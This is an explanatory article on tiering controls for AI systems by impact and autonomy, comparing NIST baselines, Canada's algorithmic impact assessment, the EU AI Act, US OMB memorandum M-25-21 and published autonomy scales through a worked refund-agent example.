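# Setting controls for AI systems by impact and autonomy: baselines, tiers and their limits

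## What a control baseline is and how a tier selects it

An organisation that runs AI systems has to decide which safeguards each one needs. It can sort the systems into a few classes and fix a set of safeguards for each class in advance. This takes less time than deciding afresh for every system, and makes it less likely that two teams with similar systems will reach different answers. Some schemes for AI rate each system on how much harm it could do and how far it acts without a person, then use the two ratings to assign its class.

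A control is a single technical or organisational safeguard, such as an approval step, a log, a permission limit or an independent test. A tier is the class to which the organisation assigns a system. A control baseline is the set of controls that every system in a tier starts with, before anyone adjusts the set for a particular system.

Two other kinds of document resemble a control baseline. A framework of outcomes sets goals and leaves the means open. For example, it might include the goal that an organisation monitors its AI systems in operation, without specifying which logs to keep or who should read them. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is of this kind. A risk register lists things that could go wrong at one organisation, usually with a likelihood, a severity and an owner for each. An auditor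 can mark each control in a baseline as present or absent, but with a framework of outcomes the auditor first has to judge whether the organisation's chosen means reach the goal. A risk register can list a danger for years without anyone adding a safeguard against it.

### A refund agent, and the words for describing it

Suppose a shop uses an AI system to handle 400 refund requests a day. The system reads customer records, sends emails and pays refunds of up to $200 without approval. This makes it an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change something outside it. A chatbot that only explained the refund policy would not be an agent.

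The agent's impact level is a rating of how bad the consequences would be if it failed or someone misused it. Its autonomy level is a rating of how far it acts without a person deciding, approving or watching. Its authority is what the shop permits it to do, which covers its actions, data, spending limits and reach. (Some sources call this "agency".) The $200 ceiling is part of the agent's authority. A checkpoint is a point where an agent must stop until a person or a fixed rule lets it continue.

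These properties can change separately. If the shop held every refund above $50 until an employee clicked "approve", it would add a checkpoint and lower the agent's autonomy, but a leak of customer records would be just as bad as before. If it raised the ceiling to $2,000 and made an employee approve every payment, the agent would have more authority and less autonomy.

### "AI" and "SI" in US documents

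American documents from late 2026 call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", because President Trump told federal agencies to use those terms in an executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), SI covers what federal law already defined as AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A spam filter can count as SI. Existing statutes, regulations and earlier documents keep the old wording, so the same agency may use "AI" in one title and "SI" in the next to mean the same thing.

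The legal definition may still change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Meanwhile, the OCC, which regulates US national banks, defines SI as the technologies in the old definition plus "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of those technologies", but this addition doesn't distinguish an SI system from an AI system.

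### Three ratings, one level

US federal agencies have used tiers and baselines for their computer systems for about twenty years, and their system is the clearest example of how a tier selects a baseline. In FISMA, the federal information security law, Congress told NIST to write two standards, one for sorting systems by risk level and one for the minimum security each category needs (NIST, 2006).

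The sorting standard is NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually cited as FIPS 199. An agency considers three kinds of loss:

- Loss of confidentiality: someone sees information they have no right to see.
- Loss of integrity: someone alters or destroys information without authorisation.
- Loss of availability: people who need the information or the system cannot get at it.

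For each, the agency rates how much the loss would harm its operations, its assets or individuals. Low means a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one, and high a severe or catastrophic one.

Under NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems*, or FIPS 200, the agency then reduces the three ratings to one by taking the highest:

system level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

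A combination rule turns several ratings into one tier. NIST calls this one the "high water mark", and it sets the tier to the highest of the three ratings. A system is therefore low-impact only if all three ratings are low, moderate-impact if at least one is moderate and none is high, and high-impact if any is high.

The rule is this strict because a compromise of one objective usually affects the others, as NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) argues. An intruder who steals an administrator's password to read records can usually change or delete them too. The drawback is that a system with one high rating and two low ones gets the full high baseline, including controls that serve only the two low-rated objectives. NIST lets agencies scale back some of these controls afterwards through tailoring.

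SP 800-53B, published in 2020, sets the low, moderate and high baselines by marking which controls from NIST's large catalogue, SP 800-53, belong to each. The low baseline has 149 entries, the moderate 287 and the high 370, according to *Baseline coverage heat map*, an unofficial reference page on cyber.trackr.live. These figures include control enhancements, which add to and strengthen a basic control. FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023), from the government programme that vets cloud services for federal use, also lists 149 for the low baseline.

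| Family of controls | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 11 | 39 | 46 |
| Contingency planning | 6 | 23 | 35 |
| System and information integrity | 6 | 18 | 28 |
| Personnel security | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| All families | 149 | 287 | 370 |

Most of the increase is between the low and moderate baselines, and it is uneven. The number of access control entries more than triples, while the number of personnel security entries stays the same. NIST also publishes a privacy baseline, which has 96 entries by the same count, applies regardless of impact level and overlaps with the other three.

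Federal agencies must use the security baselines. FISMA does not provide for waivers from standards that the Secretary of Commerce has made mandatory, as NIST notes in FIPS 200. Private organisations may choose to use the baselines.

### From rating to control list

Suppose the shop volunteers. It first rates its refund system on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and someone else could dispute each rating. A leak of names, addresses and purchase histories would do serious harm to customers, so confidentiality is moderate. An intruder who could tamper with refund requests might drain up to $80,000 a day (400 payments of $200), which is serious for a shop of ordinary size, so integrity is also moderate. If the system went down, employees could process refunds by hand for a few days and customers would merely be annoyed, so availability is low. The highest of the three ratings is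 moderate, so the shop starts with the moderate baseline, which has 287 entries.

The next step is tailoring, which means adjusting the baseline to the specific system. NIST describes several tailoring activities, and a small organization would probably need most of them.

An organization can inherit controls from someone else. If a cloud provider hosts the system, the provider's locks and guards may cover much of the physical security family, so the organization doesn't need to duplicate them. It can also drop controls that don't apply, such as those for wireless networks if the system has none.

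It can also undo part of the high water mark. If a control protects against only one kind of loss, and that loss was originally rated lower than the system's final level, the shop may use the lower baseline for that control. A risk assessment has to support the change, and the change must not weaken protection for security-relevant information. NIST lists 39 candidates that support only availability, ten that support only confidentiality and seven that support only integrity. The overshoot is therefore easiest to correct in systems like this one, where availability has the low rating. For example, NIST says a moderate system with low availability may leave out control enhancement CP-2(1), which covers coordinating the contingency plan with related plans.

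The shop will need some controls that it cannot carry out. Separation of duties, which splits a sensitive task between people so that no one can abuse it alone, is hard with four employees. The shop may instead use a compensating control, a substitute that gives comparable protection. NIST suggests that small organisations use more frequent audits, targeted training or stronger staff screening. The shop then sets the values that NIST leaves blank in many controls, such as how long an account may be idle before someone disables it. Finally, it adds any controls outside the baseline that it needs to address its own risks.

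A few lines of the result might look like this:

| Control | Lowest baseline that includes it | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Account management, AC-2 | Low | Gives the agent an account of its own |
| Least privilege, AC-6 | Moderate | Limits that account to customer records, email and refunds |
| Separation of duties, AC-5 | Moderate | Audits refunds more often instead |
| Coordination with related plans, CP-2(1) | Moderate | Leaves it out, because availability is low |
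| Account monitoring for atypical usage, AC-2(12) | High | Has to decide for itself whether to add it |
| Dual authorization, AC-3(2) | None | Has to decide for itself whether to add it |

Organisations may consider cost when they tailor a baseline, but NIST expects them to account for every control in it, record the reason for each one they remove, and get approval from the responsible officials. They must keep any control that a law or regulation requires.

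When many organisations have the same kind of system, it makes little sense for each to adjust a baseline separately. They can instead use an overlay, which is a published adjustment of a baseline for one kind of system or use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance that results from applying the tailoring rules to a baseline. FedRAMP has done much the same for cloud services, although it calls the results baselines too. It added seven controls to NIST's 149 low-impact controls and removed none, for a total of 156. Its moderate list has 323 controls, including 36 additions, and its high list has 410, including 40 additions. NIST plans overlays for AI systems, including agents, in a project now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025).

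### One axis

Under the federal scheme, impact alone determines the baseline. Suppose the shop now has the AI only draft a decision on each request, and an employee reads the draft and makes the payment. The customer records, the money at stake and the nuisance of an outage are unchanged, so the ratings stay at moderate, moderate and low. The shop gets the same 287 controls whether the AI pays refunds on its own or only drafts decisions.

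The two arrangements do seem to differ in impact, since an unsupervised agent can repeat a mistake 400 times before anyone looks. FIPS 199 doesn't prevent a rater from taking this into account, but it has no scale for it, so two raters could treat the same agent differently and both be following the standard. Also, an employee's approval mostly changes how often a loss happens, whereas the ratings concern how bad a loss would be. Likelihood is considered later, in the risk assessments that guide tailoring.

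The three objectives also don't fit some kinds of loss well. NIST designed them to protect information from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction. When the refund agent misreads a complaint and pays $180 to a customer the shop owes nothing, nobody has broken in, and the agent is using its own account, within its own limit, for the task the shop gave it. "Integrity" can be stretched to cover this error, but it wasn't written with such errors in mind.

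The catalogue does contain controls that involve human judgement. Dual authorization requires two people to approve certain actions, and another enhancement, AC-4(9), provides for human review of information flows. NIST assigns neither to any of the three baselines. It also lists insider threats among the conditions that the baselines do not address and that will probably call for extra controls. An agent with valid credentials and poor judgement is arguably closer to an insider than to an intruder. The shop can add controls to cover these gaps, but it has to identify the need itself, because the 287 controls that come with a moderate rating include no rule about when a person must approve a refund.

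## Impact levels: tiers set by how much harm a system could do

Canada, the European Union and the US federal government each have a scheme that deals with AI or automated decisions directly. All three sort systems mainly by the consequences of what the systems do. The degree of automation also counts in each scheme, but at a different point, and none of them rates it separately.

### Impact, likelihood and risk

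Impact is how bad the consequences would be if something went wrong. Likelihood is how probable it is that something goes wrong. Risk combines the two, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

risk (expected loss) = likelihood × impact

Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays out $100 on one request in every hundred. At 400 requests a day, that is four mistakes and $400 lost a day, or $146,000 a year. Suppose also that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone steals the whole customer database, which would cost the shop and its customers $1 million. The expected loss from theft is $1,000 a year. The wrong refunds are therefore the bigger risk, but the theft has the bigger impact because a single theft would cost $1 million and a single wrong refund costs $100.

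A rater also has to decide what counts as one event. If nobody checks the payments for a month, the wrong refunds add up to about $12,000, and the rater could reasonably treat the whole month as a single failure. This is one way autonomy can affect an impact rating.

Basing tiers on impact rather than likelihood of failure is practical because nobody has data on how often a system fails until it is in use. That likelihood also depends partly on the controls, which the tier is supposed to determine.

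The names of the schemes don't reliably indicate what they measure. The EU defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but a system usually enters its main regulated tier, "high-risk", because the system's use is on a list. Canada sets its "impact level" with a questionnaire that also gives points for the kind of algorithm and the source of the data.

### Canada: 169 points and four levels

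Canadian federal departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. It covers systems that make an administrative decision about a client or help an official make one. Before using such a system, a department must answer a questionnaire and publish the result. The score puts the system in one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact).

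The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, meaning what the department is doing about the risks, such as consulting the people affected or keeping an audit trail. They are worth up to 77 points. The calculation then goes as follows:

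1. Add up the risk points. This gives the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80% of the maximum (62 points or more), take 15% off the raw score. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Divide the result by 169. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

A system with a raw score of 95 is at 56%, which is Level III. If its department has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points, it would stay at Level III. Having safeguards can therefore lower a system's level, and that level determines which safeguards are compulsory.

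Adding up points also means that low scores in other areas can dilute a severe impact score, whereas under NIST's high water mark one severe rating is enough to put a system in the top tier. The questions about impact carry slightly fewer points than the questions about data. A system with the maximum score for impact and for the type of decision, and zero everywhere else, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. Even with all 22 project points, it would reach only 49%. This example is artificial, because no real system would score zero on data.

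The level then selects the controls. These are the main ones in the 2023 text of the directive:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person | A person |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
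| Explanation | General, published | To each client refused | To each client refused | To each client refused |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Continuity plan | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

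A department could also meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Other duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring outcomes and consulting lawyers.

The requirements increase most between Levels II and III. From Level III, a person must make the final decision in every case, and the process must include specific points at which people intervene. A system's level alone is enough to trigger these requirements.

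The Secretariat amended the directive on June 24, 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV. For Levels I and II, it proposed that people take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system, and that an assistant deputy minister have to approve the system.

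Autonomy affects the score through two questions in the impact area, which the Secretariat set out in *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). One is whether the system will make the decision itself ("full automation") or support an officer who makes it ("partial automation"). The other is whether the system's decisions or assessments require judgment or discretion. The answers add points like any others, so a fully automated system can still be rated Level I.

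Two published assessments show roughly how the points are divided. Canada's public services and procurement department, PSPC, assessed a prototype assistant for staff who work through a backlog of pay problems. The assistant looks up rules and recommends steps, and the staff make every decision. In PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, partial automation added 2 points and the use of judgment added 4. Using several data sources, taking input from a connected device and linking to other IT systems added 4 points each. The mitigation deduction cut the raw score from 54 to 46, which put the assistant at Level II. PSPC chose to leave decisions to staff, although the directive would have let the assistant decide cases without direct human involvement at that level.

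The Government of Canada's assessment of a machine-learning model that prioritises employment insurance cases came out lower, at Level I, with a raw score of 30 and too few mitigation points to earn the deduction. Again, no person had to be directly involved in each decision, although the department planned random manual spot checks.

### The EU AI Act: a list of uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets tiers without using a points score. It bans some practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for some others, and leaves most of the rest alone.

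A system can be high-risk in two ways under Article 6. The first covers AI that is a product such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement, education and access to public benefits. Lawmakers judged severity when they wrote the list, so a company mostly has to work out whether its use is on it.

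A system is exempt from Annex III if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. A tool that only sorts incoming documents or polishes text a person has already written may qualify, but a system that profiles individuals never does. The exemption depends on how much of the decision the AI leaves to people, which is close to a measure of autonomy.

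Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements including risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most of these are the same for every high-risk system, whether it acts alone or only advises.

Human oversight is the exception, because Article 14(3) says the oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider might build in a stop button and instruct that organisation to have a trained employee review every rejection.

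The Act's definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy", but the Act does not define those levels or match greater autonomy with particular measures. Two providers could therefore build different amounts of oversight into similar systems and each argue that its choice was commensurate. Article 14 does contain one fixed checkpoint. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

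Autonomy thus affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs, but it doesn't make a system high-risk. An agent that does something outside the two routes to high-risk classification isn't high-risk, however independently it acts.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated July 8, postponed them. The new date for Annex III systems is December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For AI in regulated products, the date moved by a year, to August 2, 2028. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They also ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child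 sexual abuse material, starting December 2, 2026.

### US agencies: the "principal basis" test

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency management, set a single upper tier for AI in US federal agencies through memorandum M-25-21. The tier, called "high-impact", covers AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in certain areas, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. The consultancy ML Strategies says these areas include civil rights and privacy; access to housing, credit, employment and education; and human health and safety.

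The definition requires both that the effect be serious enough and that the AI's output be a principal basis for the decision. The first condition concerns impact, and the second concerns how much the decision depends on the AI.

An official who decides on housing applications might see an AI score for each one. If the score is one of ten things the official weighs, it may not be a principal basis for the decision. If the official approves whatever scores above 70, it almost certainly is, even though a person signs every decision. The test therefore depends on what people actually rely on rather than on formal approval. One difficulty is that a system can become high-impact without any change to its software, for example if officials who check every score in January have stopped checking by June.

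The memorandum's minimum practices for high-impact AI are:

- testing before deployment
- an AI impact assessment
- continuing monitoring
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight and accountability
- a way for affected people to appeal
- consultation with users and the public

If a high-impact system performs badly, OMB requires the agency to have a plan to stop using it until it complies. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk, it must stop using the system altogether.

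An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices. The agency must publish the waiver, track it centrally and report it to OMB, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a note from the law firm Wiley. This process is more open than tailoring a NIST baseline, where the agency records its reasons but doesn't have to publish them.

The previous administration's memorandum, M-24-10, already combined risk assessments with waivers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It had two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". M-25-21 merged them into one, according to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Agencies no longer have to decide which kind of harm a system could do. But a system that helps decide who gets a small grant now starts from the same list of practices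 as one that helps control a dam, and the agency has to decide for itself how much more testing the dam system needs.

### The refund agent under the three schemes

The Canadian directive covers decisions that officials make under statutory powers, so it does not bind a shop. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes these decisions as having the potential to affect legal rights, privileges or interests. Suppose instead that a Canadian department uses the same agent to refund permit fees.

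The department would have to report full automation, personal information, links to other IT systems and probably a heightened risk of fraud, which all raise the score. But a wrongly refused refund is easy to reverse and does little lasting harm, so the agent would not get most of the 52 impact points. It would need about 85 points to reach Level III, which seems unlikely. At Level I or II, it could pay all 400 refunds a day without a person deciding any of them.

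The AI Act can apply directly to a business, because it covers providers that put AI systems into service in the EU wherever they are based (see the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the shop's refund agent is not high-risk, because refunds are not on the Annex III list and the agent is not part of a regulated product. Article 14 therefore does not apply to it. Its provider would still have to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

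M-25-21 applies only to federal agencies. If a US agency used the agent to refund campsite fees, the agent's output would be a principal basis for each decision, since nobody else takes part in it. But a decision about a $30 refund would probably not have a significant enough effect in any of the listed areas, in which case none of the minimum practices would apply.

Changing the agent's design gives different results in each scheme:

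| Change | Canadian directive | EU AI Act | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee approves every refund | Full automation becomes partial, presumably for fewer points | Still not high-risk | Depends on how far the employee relies on the agent |
| The ceiling rises from $200 to $2,000 | Perhaps more points for economic interests | Still not high-risk | The effect may become significant |
| The agent also decides who gets credit | New assessment, probably with more points for impact | High-risk | Probably high-impact |

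The EU column is the most predictable and depends least on how the agent works. Under the Act, an agent that scores customers for $50 of credit, with an employee approving each case, must meet the full set of high-risk requirements, while an agent that issues $2,000 refunds unsupervised faces none of them. Credit scoring is on the list for good reason, since a wrong score can keep someone from borrowing at all. But the list doesn't help the shop decide how closely to watch its refunds.

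### Whether two assessors would agree

In all three schemes, the organisation that builds or wants to use the system usually makes the first classification. Two organisations with the same system could place it in different tiers, and each has some reason to prefer the lower one.

The Canadian questionnaire calculates scores by a fixed formula, but the answers depend on the assessor's judgment. In the pay assistant's assessment, PSPC rated the effect on individuals' economic interests as "little to no impact" and referred to its use of synthetic (artificially generated) data. An assessor thinking of public servants still waiting for their pay might have chosen a higher answer. PSPC also rated the effect on health and well-being as "moderate" because the assistant would reduce stress among the staff who used it. That is a benefit, and an assessor who read the question as being about harm would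 have given a lower score.

PSPC's answers about data contained a larger discrepancy. It cited synthetic data to explain some low impact ratings, but also answered that the system would use personal information as input and that this information would directly affect the people concerned. Those two answers added 6 points, compared with 2 for partial automation. PSPC may have been thinking of the prototype in some answers and the finished system in others. A second team that based all its answers on just one of them would have reached a different total.

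The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. For risk questions, however, it can understate the risk, and a department that knows little about its system may get a lower impact level than one that has investigated it thoroughly. Some questions avoid this by including "unsure" or "unknown" among the options.

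Scores are also difficult to compare over time. An earlier version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, while the current one has 65 and 41. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warned in *AI Governance on the Ground* in August 2024 that people can misread the scores without guidance. The Secretariat has since developed a guide to make answers more consistent, listed on its page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Its description of the tool gives no figure for how often two teams reach the same level, so it is hard to tell how inconsistent the results are.

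The American test sets no numerical threshold, and published summaries of it differ. One of the two Mondaq notes uses the phrase "a principal basis". ML Strategies shortens this to "the basis", and the other Mondaq note describes outputs that "materially affect" rights, services or safety. An AI score that is one of five inputs to a decision could materially affect it without being a principal basis, and it is hardly ever "the" basis. An agency official working from a summary could therefore place the same system inside or outside the tier, depending on which summary they used.

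Outside review could catch some of these errors. Canadian departments publish their assessments, and under the 2024 draft changes, peer reviewers would examine the completed questionnaire as well as the system. But peer review is required only from Level II, so a system wrongly scored at Level I would not have to be checked by an expert.

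## Autonomy levels: how far a system acts without a person

The Canadian, European and American schemes each take some account of automation, but none has a scale for it. Engineers have published such scales since the 1970s, first for undersea robots and later for cars and AI agents. The scales differ in what they measure, and most assume that a person with a role in the process actually performs it.

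### Autonomy, capability, reliability and authority

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Autonomy is separate from capability, or what the agent can do. An agent that does well on every benchmark still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Autonomy is also separate from authority, since a program that is allowed to use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

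Reliability is whether the agent does its task properly and stays within its limits. An agent that gets one refund in ten wrong is as autonomous as one that gets one in a thousand wrong, but the shop has a much better reason to supervise the first agent.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) also separates authority from autonomy, but it defines autonomy as how independently an agent carries out decisions in practice. The shop could determine the level from the agent's settings if autonomy depended on design, but under this definition it also has to look at what its employees do.

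### Ten levels, four stages and a driver

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank wrote the best-known early scale in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In its usual short form, it has ten levels:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
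6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead and tells the person afterwards.
8. It tells the person afterwards only if asked.
9. It tells the person afterwards only if it decides to.
10. It acts alone and ignores the person.

The lower levels concern who chooses the action, the middle levels concern whether the person consents to it, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterward. A refund agent that pays small claims and sends the manager a daily report is at level 7. If it only keeps a log instead of sending a report, it is at level 8.

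In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied the idea separately to four stages of a decision: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely at another. For a refund above $200, the shop's agent might look up the order and assess the claim alone, then leave the payment to an employee.

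The engineering association SAE International took a different approach in J3016, its standard for automated driving, which runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver constantly watches the road. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a driver must be ready to take over when prompted. At level 4, the car still drives itself only in certain conditions, but it can stop safely if nobody takes over. Level 5 removes the limit on conditions. Two cars could therefore drive equally well on the same motorway but have different levels, because only one needs a person ready to take over.

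Policy documents often use a shorter set of terms, found in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A person "in the loop" approves each decision. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. A person "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall performance.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues base their five levels on the user's role:

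| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Controls it must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and decides | The user manages the plan, and invokes or approves each action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Control can pass either way, and both share a view of progress |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways for the user to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no |
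| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Requests for approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can adjust |
| L5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | An emergency off switch |

They argue that the level is a design choice, and illustrate this with an agent whose model, tools, computer and task stay the same at every level. The task is to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. At L1 the user runs the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At L2 the user and agent draft a plan together and split the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At L3 the agent runs the project and asks which areas to explore further. The user can comment or request changes but may have no way to take over. At L4 the agent picks its own sources and datasets,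 and stops only for things like a password or confirmation of the report's format. At L5 it delivers a finished report.

Some usage data supports the idea that autonomy is partly a choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with Claude Code, its agent for writing software. The median turn, the time the agent works before stopping, was about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It didn't jump when new models came out, but rose smoothly, so greater capability is probably not the whole explanation. Users may have been setting harder tasks or trusting the agent more.

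The way Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy, however, also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is L5. If not, the evaluator adds the kind of help a user gives at L4, then L3, and so on until the agent succeeds. An agent designed to run without any user involvement would therefore get a low autonomy level if it did its work badly.

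The column of required controls lists ways for a user to steer the agent, and an agent with fewer of them is more autonomous by definition. Feng and colleagues list two controls at L1 and one at L5, whereas NIST's control baselines grow with the impact level. The shop could use the table to build an L4 agent, but it would have to look elsewhere for safeguards to make up for the missing supervision.

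### Tiers defined by the fallback

The driving standard's question about who takes over reappears in Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. This is a working draft from September 2026, and its first author once ran the bank regulator OCC as acting head. The proposed "profile" is a document that records what one agent may do at one institution and the evidence that it keeps to this. Part of the profile is an autonomy tier:

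| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over when it cannot continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests only | Nobody needs to, because a person does the task | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person, continuously | Drafts one client email |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, and a person approves every material action | The person, continuously | Fills in a loan application but pauses before each entry in the bank's systems |
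| T3 | Handles the whole task within set limits and asks for help when uncertain or when a defined hazard arises | The person, after the agent hands over | Closes low-risk trading alerts and escalates unfamiliar ones |
| T4 | Acts within set limits without approval, while software blocks anything outside them | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Declines suspicious card payments within milliseconds |

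An agent without clear limits or a clear fallback gets the status U, for "unprofiled". The institution then has to fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

Hsu and colleagues assign a tier to an agent as a particular institution has set it up, so the same product can be T2 at one bank and T4 at another. They also argue that a well-built T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable.

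Six "modifiers" go on the profile beside the tier:

- data authority: how sensitive the information is that the agent may access
- reversibility: whether someone can undo its actions without a heavy penalty
- customer and market impact
- stack composability: whether the agent's tools are fixed in advance or can change from one run to the next
- accountability: who stands behind the model, the software around it and the infrastructure
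- population scope: the range of parties the agent affects

Customer and market impact is close to what other schemes call an impact level, and population scope is part of it. Hsu and colleagues record both next to the tier but give no rule for combining them. The tier also does not select a control baseline. The institution and its regulators choose from the draft's catalogue of 55 controls, and the profile records which controls the institution has chosen and whether they work.

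The two scales classify different versions of the refund agent roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Feng and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts a decision and an employee makes the payment | L1 | T0 |
| The agent handles the request, but an employee approves every payment | L1 or L4 | T2 |
| The agent pays up to $200 and passes larger claims to an employee | L4 | T3 |
| The agent pays up to $200, software blocks anything larger, and employees can only switch it off | L5 | T4, if the shop has tested what happens when it fails |

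The second row is ambiguous because approval before actions is a feature of L1, while an agent that does all the planning and asks for approval at the end resembles L4. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) planned to use these levels in a survey of software developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Pilot participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

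### Where the scales give odd answers

Suppose an employee has to approve every refund and approves them all unread. Spreading the 400 requests over an eight-hour day would allow 72 seconds for each, but at five seconds each the employee finishes in about 33 minutes. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale the agent stays at level 5, because it acts only with approval. Its level on Feng and colleagues' scale also stays the same, because that level depends on the design, though they name rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at L4. Hsu and colleagues would check the approval log. They class an agent as T2 only if reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes change or reject what the agent proposes. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the agent is T3 whatever its settings.

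Even T3 may be generous here, because it assumes that a person takes over when the agent asks for help. An employee who has stopped reading the messages may not notice that one out of 400 is a real question. If the software also has no tested safe state, the agent has no working fallback, which is closer to the description of U.

An agent might work for eight hours and then ask a person one question. None of the scales is based on hours worked or questions asked, so its level depends on what it did before asking. If it spent the day preparing 400 refunds and then asks an employee to approve the whole batch, no money has left the account. That is formally T2, although the employee may be approving $80,000 with one click. If it paid refunds all day and asked only about a customer whose records conflicted, it is T3, and any mistakes in those refunds have already cost the shop money. On Feng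 and colleagues' scale, both agents are probably L4.

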